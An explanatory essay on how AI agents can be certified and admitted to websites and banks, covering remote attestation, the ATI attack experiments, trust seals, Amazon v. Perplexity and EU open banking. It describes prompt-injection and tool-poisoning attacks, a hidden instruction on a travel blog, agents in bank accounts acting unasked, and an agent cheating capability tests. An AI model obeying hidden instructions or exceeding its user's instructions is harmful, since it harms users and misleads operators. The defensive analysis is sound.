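Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and the scaffold supplies tools and memory. The operator also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model. A claim about composition includes the version of each part.

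Permission comes from outside the agent. If a user sets a €200 limit, that permission stays the same when the operator replaces the model.

Claims about behaviour cover both what an agent can do and what it will do. For example, an agent may be able to find the cheapest morning flight but still book the evening one.

Proposals for certifying agents often mix these claims. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that cover an agent's tools, how far it may act without supervision, its capabilities and how it handles sensitive data. They include capabilities partly because strong agents may trick weak ones more easily, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. Hadfield and colleagues propose registry profiles with a similar mixture.

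### How remote attestation works

When a telephone carrier attests to a caller's number, it signs its own opinion. In remote attestation a chip produces the statement, and the chip's owner can't easily falsify it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the general scheme for the IETF. They wrote it for computers of all kinds, and one of their examples is a bank that refuses to transact with a system that isn't known to be in a good state. For the flight agent, it could work like this:

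1. The chip's manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the operator's server starts, a small program in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the operating system, which hashes the agent's software, system prompt and tools. No program can alter the record of its own hash.
3. The airline sends the server a random number.
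4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number, so the operator can't reuse a report from last month.
5. A verifier, which may be a separate company, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
6. The verifier sends its result to the airline, which decides what the agent may do. It could let an unverified agent search for fares but not hold seats, for example.

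Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to an employer's background check, because the airline receives the report and asks somebody else to assess it. In the alternative, which they compare to a passport, the operator first gets a signed result from the verifier, which it can then show to any website. The signed result is quicker to check, and the website never sees the underlying report, which may be confidential. But the result describes the agent as it was on the day of issue.

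Either way, the airline must trust the chip's manufacturer, the verifier and whoever wrote the list of approved values, instead of relying on the operator to be honest about its software. Attestation hardware can also be broken, particularly by somebody with physical possession of the machine, which an agent's operator may have.

### A parts list for an agent

A verifier would need a list of an agent's parts, like the bill of materials a manufacturer keeps for a product, but some of those parts are hard to identify precisely.

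| Part of the flight agent | What the list can record | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the operator's own server | A hash of the model's file | The model's answers to new input |
| Model that another company hosts | A name and version | Anything the host changes without renaming the model |
| System prompt | A hash of the text | The user's request |
| Harness | A hash of the program | Settings that it loads while running |
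| Web search tool | A hash of the program | The pages it returns |
| Memory | A hash at one moment | Everything the agent stores afterwards |

Hosted models are a serious gap. Many operators rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and never have the model file, so they can't hash it. The company would have to attest to its own servers, and the operator would have to attach that report to its own report.

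The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, in which a manufacturer can publish approved values for verifiers, may provide a standard format for such lists. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists it as being in its tenth numbered draft in March 2026.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiments

In November 2026, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reported how well checks on an agent's composition, identity and permissions work together. The researchers simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student admissions, financial aid and similar work. When an agent sent a request, a program outside the AI model checked the sender's key and whether a recognised organisation vouched for it. The program then compared the receiving agent's model, web search tool and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. Whenever an agent tried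 to read or change a database, the program also checked that agent's permission.

The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack, generally with five wordings, five models and three repeats of each, which makes 75 trials per attack. A panel of AI models judged whether each attack had failed. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the approved model for another | 0% | 100% |
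| Replace the search tool with a poisoned one | 79% | 100% |
| Add a hidden order to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Resubmit a transaction that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
| Tell another organisation to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Hide an instruction in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| Combine private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

For three of the 14 attacks, the researchers measured only some of the steps and worked out the rest from the design. Without those three, the overall rate rose from 40% to 80%.

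The swapped model is the best argument for checking an agent's composition. The substitute, an old OpenAI model called GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work, so nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. An operator that charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one would be equally hard to catch from outside.

Without any checks, attacks failed only when the model itself refused. Two models never resisted the instruction hidden in data, while another resisted it 93% of the time. The test used mostly small models from 2024, so current ones might refuse more often.

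The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, or about 0.02% of a one-second model call, and most of that time went to verifying signatures. Comparing the model and the tool took 0.2 microseconds, not counting the hash of the system prompt. Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with the checks and 91% without them. The researchers didn't measure performance under heavy load.

The 100% results are less impressive than they look. The whole simulation ran as one program on one computer, so the checking software could read an agent's settings directly instead of relying on a report from another company's machine. There was no attestation hardware, and the software didn't measure the harness or the host computer. It identified the search tool by the names of its module and function, so an edit that kept both names could presumably have escaped notice.

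The experiments checked the agent that received a request, but an airline would also want to check the agent that sent it. The researchers released separate software that does this. The sender's organisation records the approved model, tools and prompt in the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running. In October 2026 they found no open-source agent-governance tool that let another organisation check what an agent is running. But they didn't run the attacks against the released software, and the report comes from the sender's own computer, so a dishonest operator could send a false one. The experiments therefore show that software can compare an accurate description of an agent with an approved list, which is easier than making sure the description is accurate.

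### Testing an agent with questions

Hashes don't show whether an agent does its job well. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory that would test this by asking agents questions. The directory would work like the Domain Name System, which turns web names into internet addresses, except that an agent's name would also include what the agent can do, such as "DocumentTranslation".

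Suppose an agent claims that it can judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The directory sends it a text with a known answer. The agent returns a label and a confidence score, and the directory compares them with the right answer and the accuracy the agent claims. A mistake can lead to more questions or to removal from the directory. Huang and colleagues write that a correct answer validates the capability only "for that specific challenge".

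One question proves almost nothing here, because an agent that guesses will be right a third of the time. Asking more questions exposes guessing, since a guessing agent would get ten in a row right only once in about 59,000 attempts. But an agent that is right 80% of the time would still get all ten right in about one attempt in nine.

Rare mistakes take far more tests to detect than common ones. If an agent makes 300 test bookings without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an operator whose agents make a million bookings a year would get about 10,000 of them wrong.

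Even that estimate is valid only if real bookings resemble the test, which is harder to ensure for an agent than for a solar inverter in a type test. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can be very capable in one area and weak in another, and that small changes in wording can affect them. An agent that reads a tidy fare table correctly may fail when the baggage fee appears in a pop-up. A dishonest agent can also forward a question to a better agent and return that agent's answer.

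Huang and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, for example to prove that an agent has access to a patient database without revealing any patient's data. Such proofs suit claims with an exact mathematical form, such as that an agent holds a certain key or has run a certain calculation, but the claim that an agent is good at reading fare tables has no such form.

### What a certified agent can still do

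Suppose the flight agent passes a hardware check, then opens a travel blog that contains an invisible instruction to book through a particular reseller, and obeys it. The agent's model, system prompt and tools still match the approved list, because the instruction came from the page. This explains why the checks in the ATI experiments had no effect on attacks that hid instructions in data. A fraudster can also run an unmodified, approved agent and ask it to buy tickets with a stolen card.

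Updates also cause trouble. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes its hash, so the agent no longer matches the approved list even though it probably behaves as before. A new model may behave very differently, in which case earlier test results are weak evidence of what it will do. If a full round of tests takes two weeks and the operator updates its agent every week, each version will be replaced before its tests finish. The verifier could instead approve anything the operator signs, but then the airline would have to trust the operator again.

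An agent's behaviour can also change without an update, as its memory fills up. Chan and colleagues note that claims about future behaviour may become outdated the longer an agent operates. They want certificates to cover only what somebody can feasibly know about an agent, because anything more could create a false sense of security.

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) tries to solve the problem of updates by using certificates that expire. Each certificate covers a single deployment, defined by its model, data, possible actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and purpose. The issuer can revoke a certificate after a serious incident or if the model drifts, and a hospital's or insurer's software can check its status automatically.

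This seems a good way to handle permission, but the decision to issue a certificate rests on claims about behaviour. The deployment gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and each must reach a threshold. The certificate includes a hash of the supporting records, which prevents anyone from secretly altering them later but doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate. No accepted measure of alignment predicts what an agent will do on a page it has never seen.

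### Claims worth asking for

Some claims about an agent stay true whatever the model does, because ordinary software enforces them.

| Claim | What can support it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| It may spend up to €200 | A signature from the user's bank | When it expires or the user withdraws it |
| It can search and book but not send email | A hardware report that covers its tools | When the operator adds a tool |
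| A person approves each purchase | A hardware report that covers the harness | When the operator changes the harness |
| It runs a particular model and prompt | A hardware report | At the next update |
| It books the right flight 99% of the time | Tests | At the next update, or on an unfamiliar website |
| It never obeys hidden instructions | Nothing at present | – |

A spending limit holds even if a hidden instruction takes control of the agent. A fixed list of tools also limits the damage, because an agent that can only call the airline's search and booking functions cannot email the user's passport number to a thief. The list protects much less if it includes a web browser, because an agent can do nearly anything online with one.

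The ATI experiments include an example of enforcement outside the model. One organisation's agent told another's to mark a student as graduated. The second agent saved the change when the checks were absent, but when they were present, the software blocked it. The request had passed the identity and composition checks, but outsiders had no permission to alter those records. Such rules can miss requests that lack the details they look for. The rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number, which some models left out, so it stopped only 75% of attempts.

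The second organisation needed no proof from the first, because it enforced the rule on its own database. An airline can do the same for many risks, for example by capping the number of seats one customer can hold. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that someone who receives software written by an agent can test the code without knowing how reliable the agent is. Attestation is more useful for promises the airline can't enforce or observe, such as a promise that a person will approve each purchase in advance.

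### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

If neither hardware nor a signature can verify a claim, a certifier has to judge it. The best evidence on how this can go wrong concerns TRUSTe, the seller of privacy seals that Chan and colleagues cite as a warning. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a security company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each website form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

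Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, or compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, and 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the very parties it should keep out. A site with a bad reputation has more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to stop it from getting one.

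TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing by refusing them. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Its membership became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later turned out to be untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that well-known early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later benefited worse sites.

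TRUSTe (2006) had already disputed an earlier version of the study. It wrote that 12% of applicants failed, that every site it certified had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. But it conceded that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

The privacy objection is partly fair, because the seal covered a site's stated practices and not the quality of its conduct. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and signing up there led to 485 different emails a week. The certificate may have been accurate, but few visitors would have understood that it covered only stated practices. People could similarly misread "attested agent" as "safe agent".

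The seals also went out of date. The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and its chief executive called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). An annual check, even if done on time, would be close to useless for an agent that changes every week.

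A stricter seal did better. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, and only three of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, although with numbers this small the difference could be chance. It had issued just 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed the scheme to new applicants. A certifier that tests agents thoroughly would probably also struggle to keep up, and it would have to repeat its work after each update. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and publishing complaints about the sites they approve. Both ideas would suit agents, and liability would give a certifier some of the motive a stockbroker has to check.

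### Google's Web Environment Integrity plan

An accurate proof can still do harm if websites turn away everyone who lacks it. This was the main objection to Google's May 2023 proposal for attestation in web browsers. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, described how a website could request a token from a browser to show that the browser was running in a trusted environment. The device's operating system would normally supply the token, and the website would check its signature.

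Google wanted to reduce fraud, such as fake users who buy up concert tickets or spread spam. Wiser also hoped that tokens would be a more private replacement for fingerprinting. 9to5Google also lists detecting hijacked accounts and cheating in online games as uses.

Critics expected websites to make the token compulsory. One person in the discussion feared that parts of the web would lock out owners of modified phones. EFF's *WEI?* argued that some sites would block anyone without an approved operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to compete. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* begins its case against the plan with the Bell telephone system, which banned outside equipment for decades.

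Wiser shared the concern about giving websites this power and suggested a "holdback", in which some devices that qualified for a token would not get one. Suppose the holdback is 10%. A ticket shop that refuses visitors without tokens would then lose a tenth of its honest customers with approved devices, so it has a strong reason to admit visitors without tokens. But a bot without a token could pass for one of these customers. Wiser acknowledged that companies fighting fraud expected less benefit from tokens with a holdback. By September 2023 Google had accepted that the holdback didn't go far enough. According to minutes published by the W3C (2023), which sets web standards, neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it.

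The token would also have proved less than it seemed to. Rick Byers, who works on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, pointed out that somebody could attach a bot-controlled keyboard and mouse to an approved device and have AI imitate a person. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chromium project, added that a website must always allow for malicious visitors on legitimate devices, because human labour is cheap.

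Google dropped its Web Environment Integrity plan in November 2023 but kept a narrower version for web content inside Android apps. Apple had already introduced a similar scheme. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes The Register's view that Apple's scheme was less worrying because far fewer people use its browser, Safari. On that view, the danger of a scheme depends on its owner's market power as well as its design.

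With attestation for agents, the right to control one's own phone matters less, because an agent usually runs on a company's server, but the barrier to newcomers matters just as much. If airlines demanded proof of an approved model, they would probably approve models from a few large companies. A start-up with its own model, or a person running an open one on a laptop, would be in the position of a new browser in 2023. Proof of permission creates less of a barrier for newcomers, because a bank's signature on a €200 limit is equally valid whichever model spends the money.

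## Amazon v. Perplexity and European open banking: who may turn an agent away

A website can refuse to deal with an agent even if the agent signs its requests, keeps to a €200 limit and proves which model it runs. American shops may generally choose which agents to admit, but in August 2026 an appeals court declined to let Amazon use an anti-hacking law against an agent that accessed its site despite being refused. Banks in the European Union have much less choice, because since 2019 they have had to admit any licensed company that a customer authorises.

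### How Comet shops on Amazon

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. It includes an optional assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. The appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) explains how the assistant works.

Suppose a user asks the assistant in Perplexity's browser to buy a kettle on Amazon. The browser loads Amazon's page, and the assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser follows them. If the user is logged in, the assistant works inside the user's account, where Amazon stores payment details, addresses and past orders. Every request that reaches Amazon comes from the user's computer, and Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant in the user-agent header.

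Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and repeated this after the release. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. It accuses Perplexity of deliberately changing the header after Amazon first detected and blocked the assistant, which Perplexity disputes. Cloudflare had made a similar accusation about Perplexity's crawlers a few months before the lawsuit.

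Amazon publicly argued that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", as Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported. For Perplexity, operating openly meant identifying its assistant to a company that had already promised to turn it away.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking that dates from 1984, and a similar Californian law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the assistant out of its store until the case was decided. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

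- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do
- obtained information in this way
- obtained it from a "protected" computer, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco indicated at a hearing that the decision was close, then granted the injunction in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She counted the hours Amazon's staff spent on tools to detect and block Comet toward Amazon's losses. By that reasoning, almost any large website that tries to block an agent will reach the $5,000 loss threshold, since 50 hours of work at $100 an hour is enough.

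Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers

The main dispute on appeal was over the first item in the list. Perplexity argued that only the user's computer had ever connected to Amazon's, and that Perplexity itself had received only screenshots of pages Amazon had already sent to its customer. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address and card number at checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop's website.

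Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click. Perplexity had written that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers chose each step. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook had sued Power Ventures, a company that combined a user's social networks on one page. Power Ventures had sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent and carried on after Facebook told it to stop, which looks a lot like Perplexity's situation. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA.

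Several outside groups filed briefs. In one, the digital rights group EFF, the browser maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two others explained that only the browser communicates with the website's server, while the assistant analyses a page the browser has already displayed. Smith called this the clearest account of the system and quoted it at length. Mozilla had its own interest in the case, because a rule that a browser's maker "accesses" every site its users visit could have applied to Firefox too.

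EFF also defends automated access in general, arguing that it lets journalists investigate discrimination, archives preserve old web pages and shoppers find the best price. It says publishers and large technology companies are threatening this openness. The argument is strongest for public pages. An assistant inside a logged-in account has access to a home address and a payment card, so Amazon has a better case for controlling access there than a news site has for its front page.

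On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. It also held that Perplexity had not used this tool to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one, and Perplexity did not do that just by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

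The court distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because the judges in 2016 had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. This distinction is fairly thin, but the court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, customers who switched on the assistant might be guilty of helping it.

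Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It argued that the assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option, but the court doubted how much customers would blame Amazon for a tool they had chosen themselves. Amazon's security expert described several risks, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the problems and that the company had since dealt with them.

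### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws, on the evidence so far. Smith wrote that the ruling does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's costs counted as a loss, because it didn't need to. It left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's computers. It also left open whether Amazon could win under other laws, such as tort law. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

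On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where the main dispute was still unresolved in early November.

The reasoning depends heavily on where the agent runs. The agent that books the flight to Berlin uses a rented browser in a data centre, so its requests come from computers that its operator controls. An airline could argue that this operator does enter its system, even if the agent clicks the same buttons as Comet. The ruling doesn't settle that argument, and it gives operators a reason to move their agents onto users' own computers, where they are hardest to tell apart from people.

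Lawyers disagree about how much Perplexity has gained. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but thought Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. If only the user of a tool is responsible, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead. Goldman expects courts to examine closely how each operator helps its users and to hold some operators responsible for helping too much, though nobody has yet defined how much that is. That would produce inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

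Goldman also considers what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If the users, rather than Perplexity, are accessing Amazon, Amazon might pursue them for breaking its terms. It seems more likely to close their accounts than to sue them, since suing customers would be bad publicity. But if every website could write such terms and enforce them in court, people would have to read each site's terms before letting any software help them.

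The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon can still try to detect and block agents, which is what it did next.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's newly launched assistant. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. In October a report in The Verge found that the blocking had spread to travel, banking and local services; Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes that report at length. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, adds some of the companies' explanations.

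| Company | What it does about outside agents | Explanation it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse; users report that agents from xAI, OpenAI and Instinct fail too | Security, privacy and transparency |
| eBay | Bans unauthorised agents that buy for users | Its rules for users |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence | Its licensing programme |
| Delta Air Lines | Agents can't book tickets | It has no connection for outside booking agents |
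| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in as customers | Too risky for clients and the bank |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Control over logins and "the experience" |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Admit Muse under a partnership with Meta | – |
| Shopify | Opens its network of shops to agents | – |

Some of these blocks may be accidental. The Verge reported that Delta was stopping agents from booking, but Delta didn't confirm that it was blocking any on purpose. Users also had trouble at Amtrak and Cars.com, which may or may not have changed their policies. Muse failed checks at Walmart, a Meta partner, because of a system that Walmart says it didn't build to stop Muse. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, also notes that sites can mistake agents for scrapers. A signed request would help in such cases, since the shop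 wants to let the agent in.

The banks have the best security argument. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that large American banks had found outside agents working in customers' accounts, usually because customers had given them a username and password. Some agents appeared to do things nobody had asked for, and some contacted the banks' call centres. Many banks couldn't tell whether an agent was following its user's instructions. One bank executive also found it hard to tell agents apart or to know whether the customer had authorised an agent.

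It's hard to judge how common this is. Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents but told Mills it hadn't seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). But even a few cases could be serious. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned that customers who share their passwords may have to bear the loss if an agent does something they didn't want. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a bank can't treat such a payment as unauthorised.

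Most American banks are therefore moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not move money. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already have it. This is a sensible compromise for the banks, but it still carries some risk. A fraudster who controls an agent could learn when the customer's salary arrives and which companies the customer pays, then use those details to impersonate one of the companies.

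Shops have more to gain commercially from blocking agents. Goswami (2026) explains in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that retailers like Amazon want customers to view pages where the retailers can sell advertising and suggest further purchases. An agent shopping for a single item ignores the advertising and suggestions. Amazon also has its own agents. According to Modern Retail, it expects its shopping assistant, Rufus, to bring in more than $10 billion of sales a year. Its Buy For Me feature buys from other companies' websites. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but it would have a commercial reason to block even a competitor's perfectly safe agent.

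Operators answer that a shop that turns away an agent turns away the customer who sent it, a reply that Neely (2026) attributes to Meta in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge). xAI's owner, Elon Musk, responded to Amazon's blocks by suggesting he might start a competing shop. Meta has made agreements with retailers instead. Neely thinks the blocks could be a bargaining position, since Yelp's condition amounts to a price list, or the start of a lasting split between sites open to agents and sites closed to them. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that in November some retailers were still admitting shopping agents and others were still blocking them.

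If access depends on agreements, large operators have an advantage. Walmart will negotiate with Meta, but probably not with two people who have built a new agent. The number of agreements also grows quickly, since 1,000 operators dealing separately with 10,000 shops would need 10 million. Platforms like Shopify reduce this number by deciding for many shops at once, but this shifts the power to admit or refuse agents from the shops to the platform.

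### Europe's fight over bank passwords

European banks had the same argument about shared passwords well before AI agents existed. From the mid-2000s, the German company Sofort let people pay online shops by bank transfer. The customer typed an online banking PIN and a one-time code into Sofort's page, and Sofort's software logged in to the bank and made the transfer. Shops liked this because it was cheaper than card payments and they knew at once that the money was on its way.

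German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter these codes on outside websites. The banks said this was for security, but they also ran a payment service that competed with Sofort. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that the terms broke competition law. It didn't accept that the ban was a necessary part of a consistent security policy. American banks now invoke much the same terms against agents, and the Ninth Circuit left Amazon able to use terms of this kind.

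The European Union then replaced the argument with a system of licences, usually called open banking. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) dates from 2015, and the detailed technical rules, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, have applied since 14 September 2019. PSD2 recognises two kinds of outside service. An account information service reads balances and transactions, for example for a budgeting app, and a payment initiation service starts a payment from the customer's account.

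### How a licensed company gets in

Suppose the flight agent's operator wants to pay the airline directly from the user's bank account in Spain.

1. The operator applies to a national regulator, for example in Lithuania. To initiate payments it needs €50,000 of starting capital, insurance against claims and a security policy that the regulator accepts. The licence is then valid throughout the European Union.
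2. An approved issuer gives the operator a digital certificate that contains its name, its licence number, its regulator and the services it may offer.
3. The operator's server presents the certificate when it connects to the Spanish bank. The bank checks it and may not insist on a contract first.
4. The bank asks its customer to approve the payment with two independent proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint.
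5. The bank makes the payment and tells the operator that it has started.

A company that only reads accounts needs insurance and a registration, but no minimum capital.

The approval in step 4 is valid for one amount and one payee. If the customer approves €180 to the airline and the agent then changes the amount to €340, the bank must reject the payment. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction to book through a reseller, it has to request approval for a payment to that reseller, and the bank must show the customer who is being paid. This protects the customer better than a password in the agent's memory, as long as the customer reads the screen. The agent generally can't pay while the customer is asleep, although banks may waive the second proof in some cases, such as online payments of up to €30 or payments to payees on the customer's trusted list.

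A bank can refuse a licensed company access to a customer's account only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, so it can't turn a company away for competing with the bank's own app. It has to report the incident to its regulator and tell the customer why it refused, unless telling the customer would compromise security or break another law.

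Licences also make Sybil attacks expensive. A company that loses its licence can't return the next day under a new name, because it would need new capital, new insurance and another review by a regulator. But a certificate can outlast the licence if nobody tells the issuer, so a careful bank also checks the regulators' public register.

PSD2 also sets out who bears the losses. If a customer never authorised a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the payment went through an outside service. If that service was at fault, it must then compensate the bank. In the United States, a customer who has shared a password may get no refund. But the European refund doesn't cover an agent's bad judgement. If an agent picks a flight on the wrong day and the customer approves the €180 payment, the customer has authorised it.

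### Four queries a day

An account information service may query an account whenever the customer is actively asking for the information. Otherwise, it may do so at most four times in 24 hours, unless the bank agrees to more and the customer consents. The limit protects the bank's computers from apps that would check every account every few seconds.

Four evenly spaced queries a day are six hours apart. An agent that waits for a salary to arrive before it pays the rent would learn about the salary three hours late on average and six hours late at worst. That delay is acceptable for paying rent but too long to catch a fraudulent payment as it happens.

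The rule depends on knowing when a customer is asking, which is much less clear with an agent. If a user says once, in January, "tell me whenever I can afford the flight", the agent's checks in March could count as either the user's continuing request or unattended queries. Operators of AI assistants and website owners similarly disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person has asked for a page. In banking, at least, both sides have a default in the limit of four unattended queries, and a regulator can decide what counts as a customer's request.

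### How banks obstructed access

The banks had to build the access points at their own expense, let competitors use them for free, and help those competitors win over the banks' customers. Many did the minimum. The regulation included some safeguards against this. A bank that built a separate interface for outside companies had to make it as reliable and fast as the one its own customers used, and publish quarterly figures for comparison. If the interface failed to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds, outside companies could assume it was down and use the ordinary customer website instead, though they still had to identify themselves. National regulators could exempt a bank from this fallback if its interface worked well.

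Much of the obstruction took the form of extra steps, because it's easier to measure whether an interface responds than whether it's pleasant to use. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank regulators, published an opinion on which practices counted as obstacles. They included making customers type in their long account number and making them prove their identity twice for a single payment. A bank could send customers to its own page, but not if this took more steps than using its app. In February 2021 the authority was still asking national regulators to make banks remove these obstacles, and said they should take stronger measures if the obstacles remained after the end of April.

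Some of the friction came from the law, which originally required customers to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days for each budgeting app they used. Many who forgot lost the connection. The European Union extended the interval to 180 days from July 2023. Shorter intervals limit the damage from apps people have forgotten, but they also cut off apps people rely on.

PSD2 didn't prescribe a single technical standard either, so companies had to deal with thousands of banks whose interfaces differed in detail. Specialist firms began to offer one connection to all of them. Visa bought one of the largest, Tink, for €1.8 billion in 2022. A small company may have a legal right to connect to every bank and still depend on such an intermediary in practice.

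Britain, which introduced open banking while still in the European Union, went further. Its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to pay for a body that wrote a common standard. By 2024, more than 10 million people and businesses there were using open banking. Enforcement and a common standard seem to have mattered at least as much as the right of access.

### The successor to PSD2

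The European Commission proposed a replacement for PSD2 in June 2023. Most of the new rules are in a regulation, which applies directly, whereas countries had to turn PSD2 into national law and sometimes interpreted it differently. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The new law has a long transition period, so banks will work under PSD2's access rules until at least the second half of 2027.

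The Commission's proposal would write a list of forbidden obstacles into the law itself and require nearly every bank to run a dedicated interface. In return, it would drop the general duty to maintain a fallback. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard that shows which companies can see their accounts and lets them withdraw access. The dashboard may be the most useful part for customers who have tried several agents and forgotten some of them.

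In October 2024 the US consumer finance regulator issued a similar rule, which would have required banks to share customers' data with companies the customers had authorised. A year later, a federal court barred the regulator from enforcing the rule while it was being reconsidered. The rule covered data but not payments, so it wouldn't have given agents a right to move money.

### Discretion to refuse and a duty to admit

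| | An American website | A bank under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which agents enter | The owner | A regulator, by granting a licence |
| What an agent must show | Whatever the owner asks | A certificate and the customer's approval |
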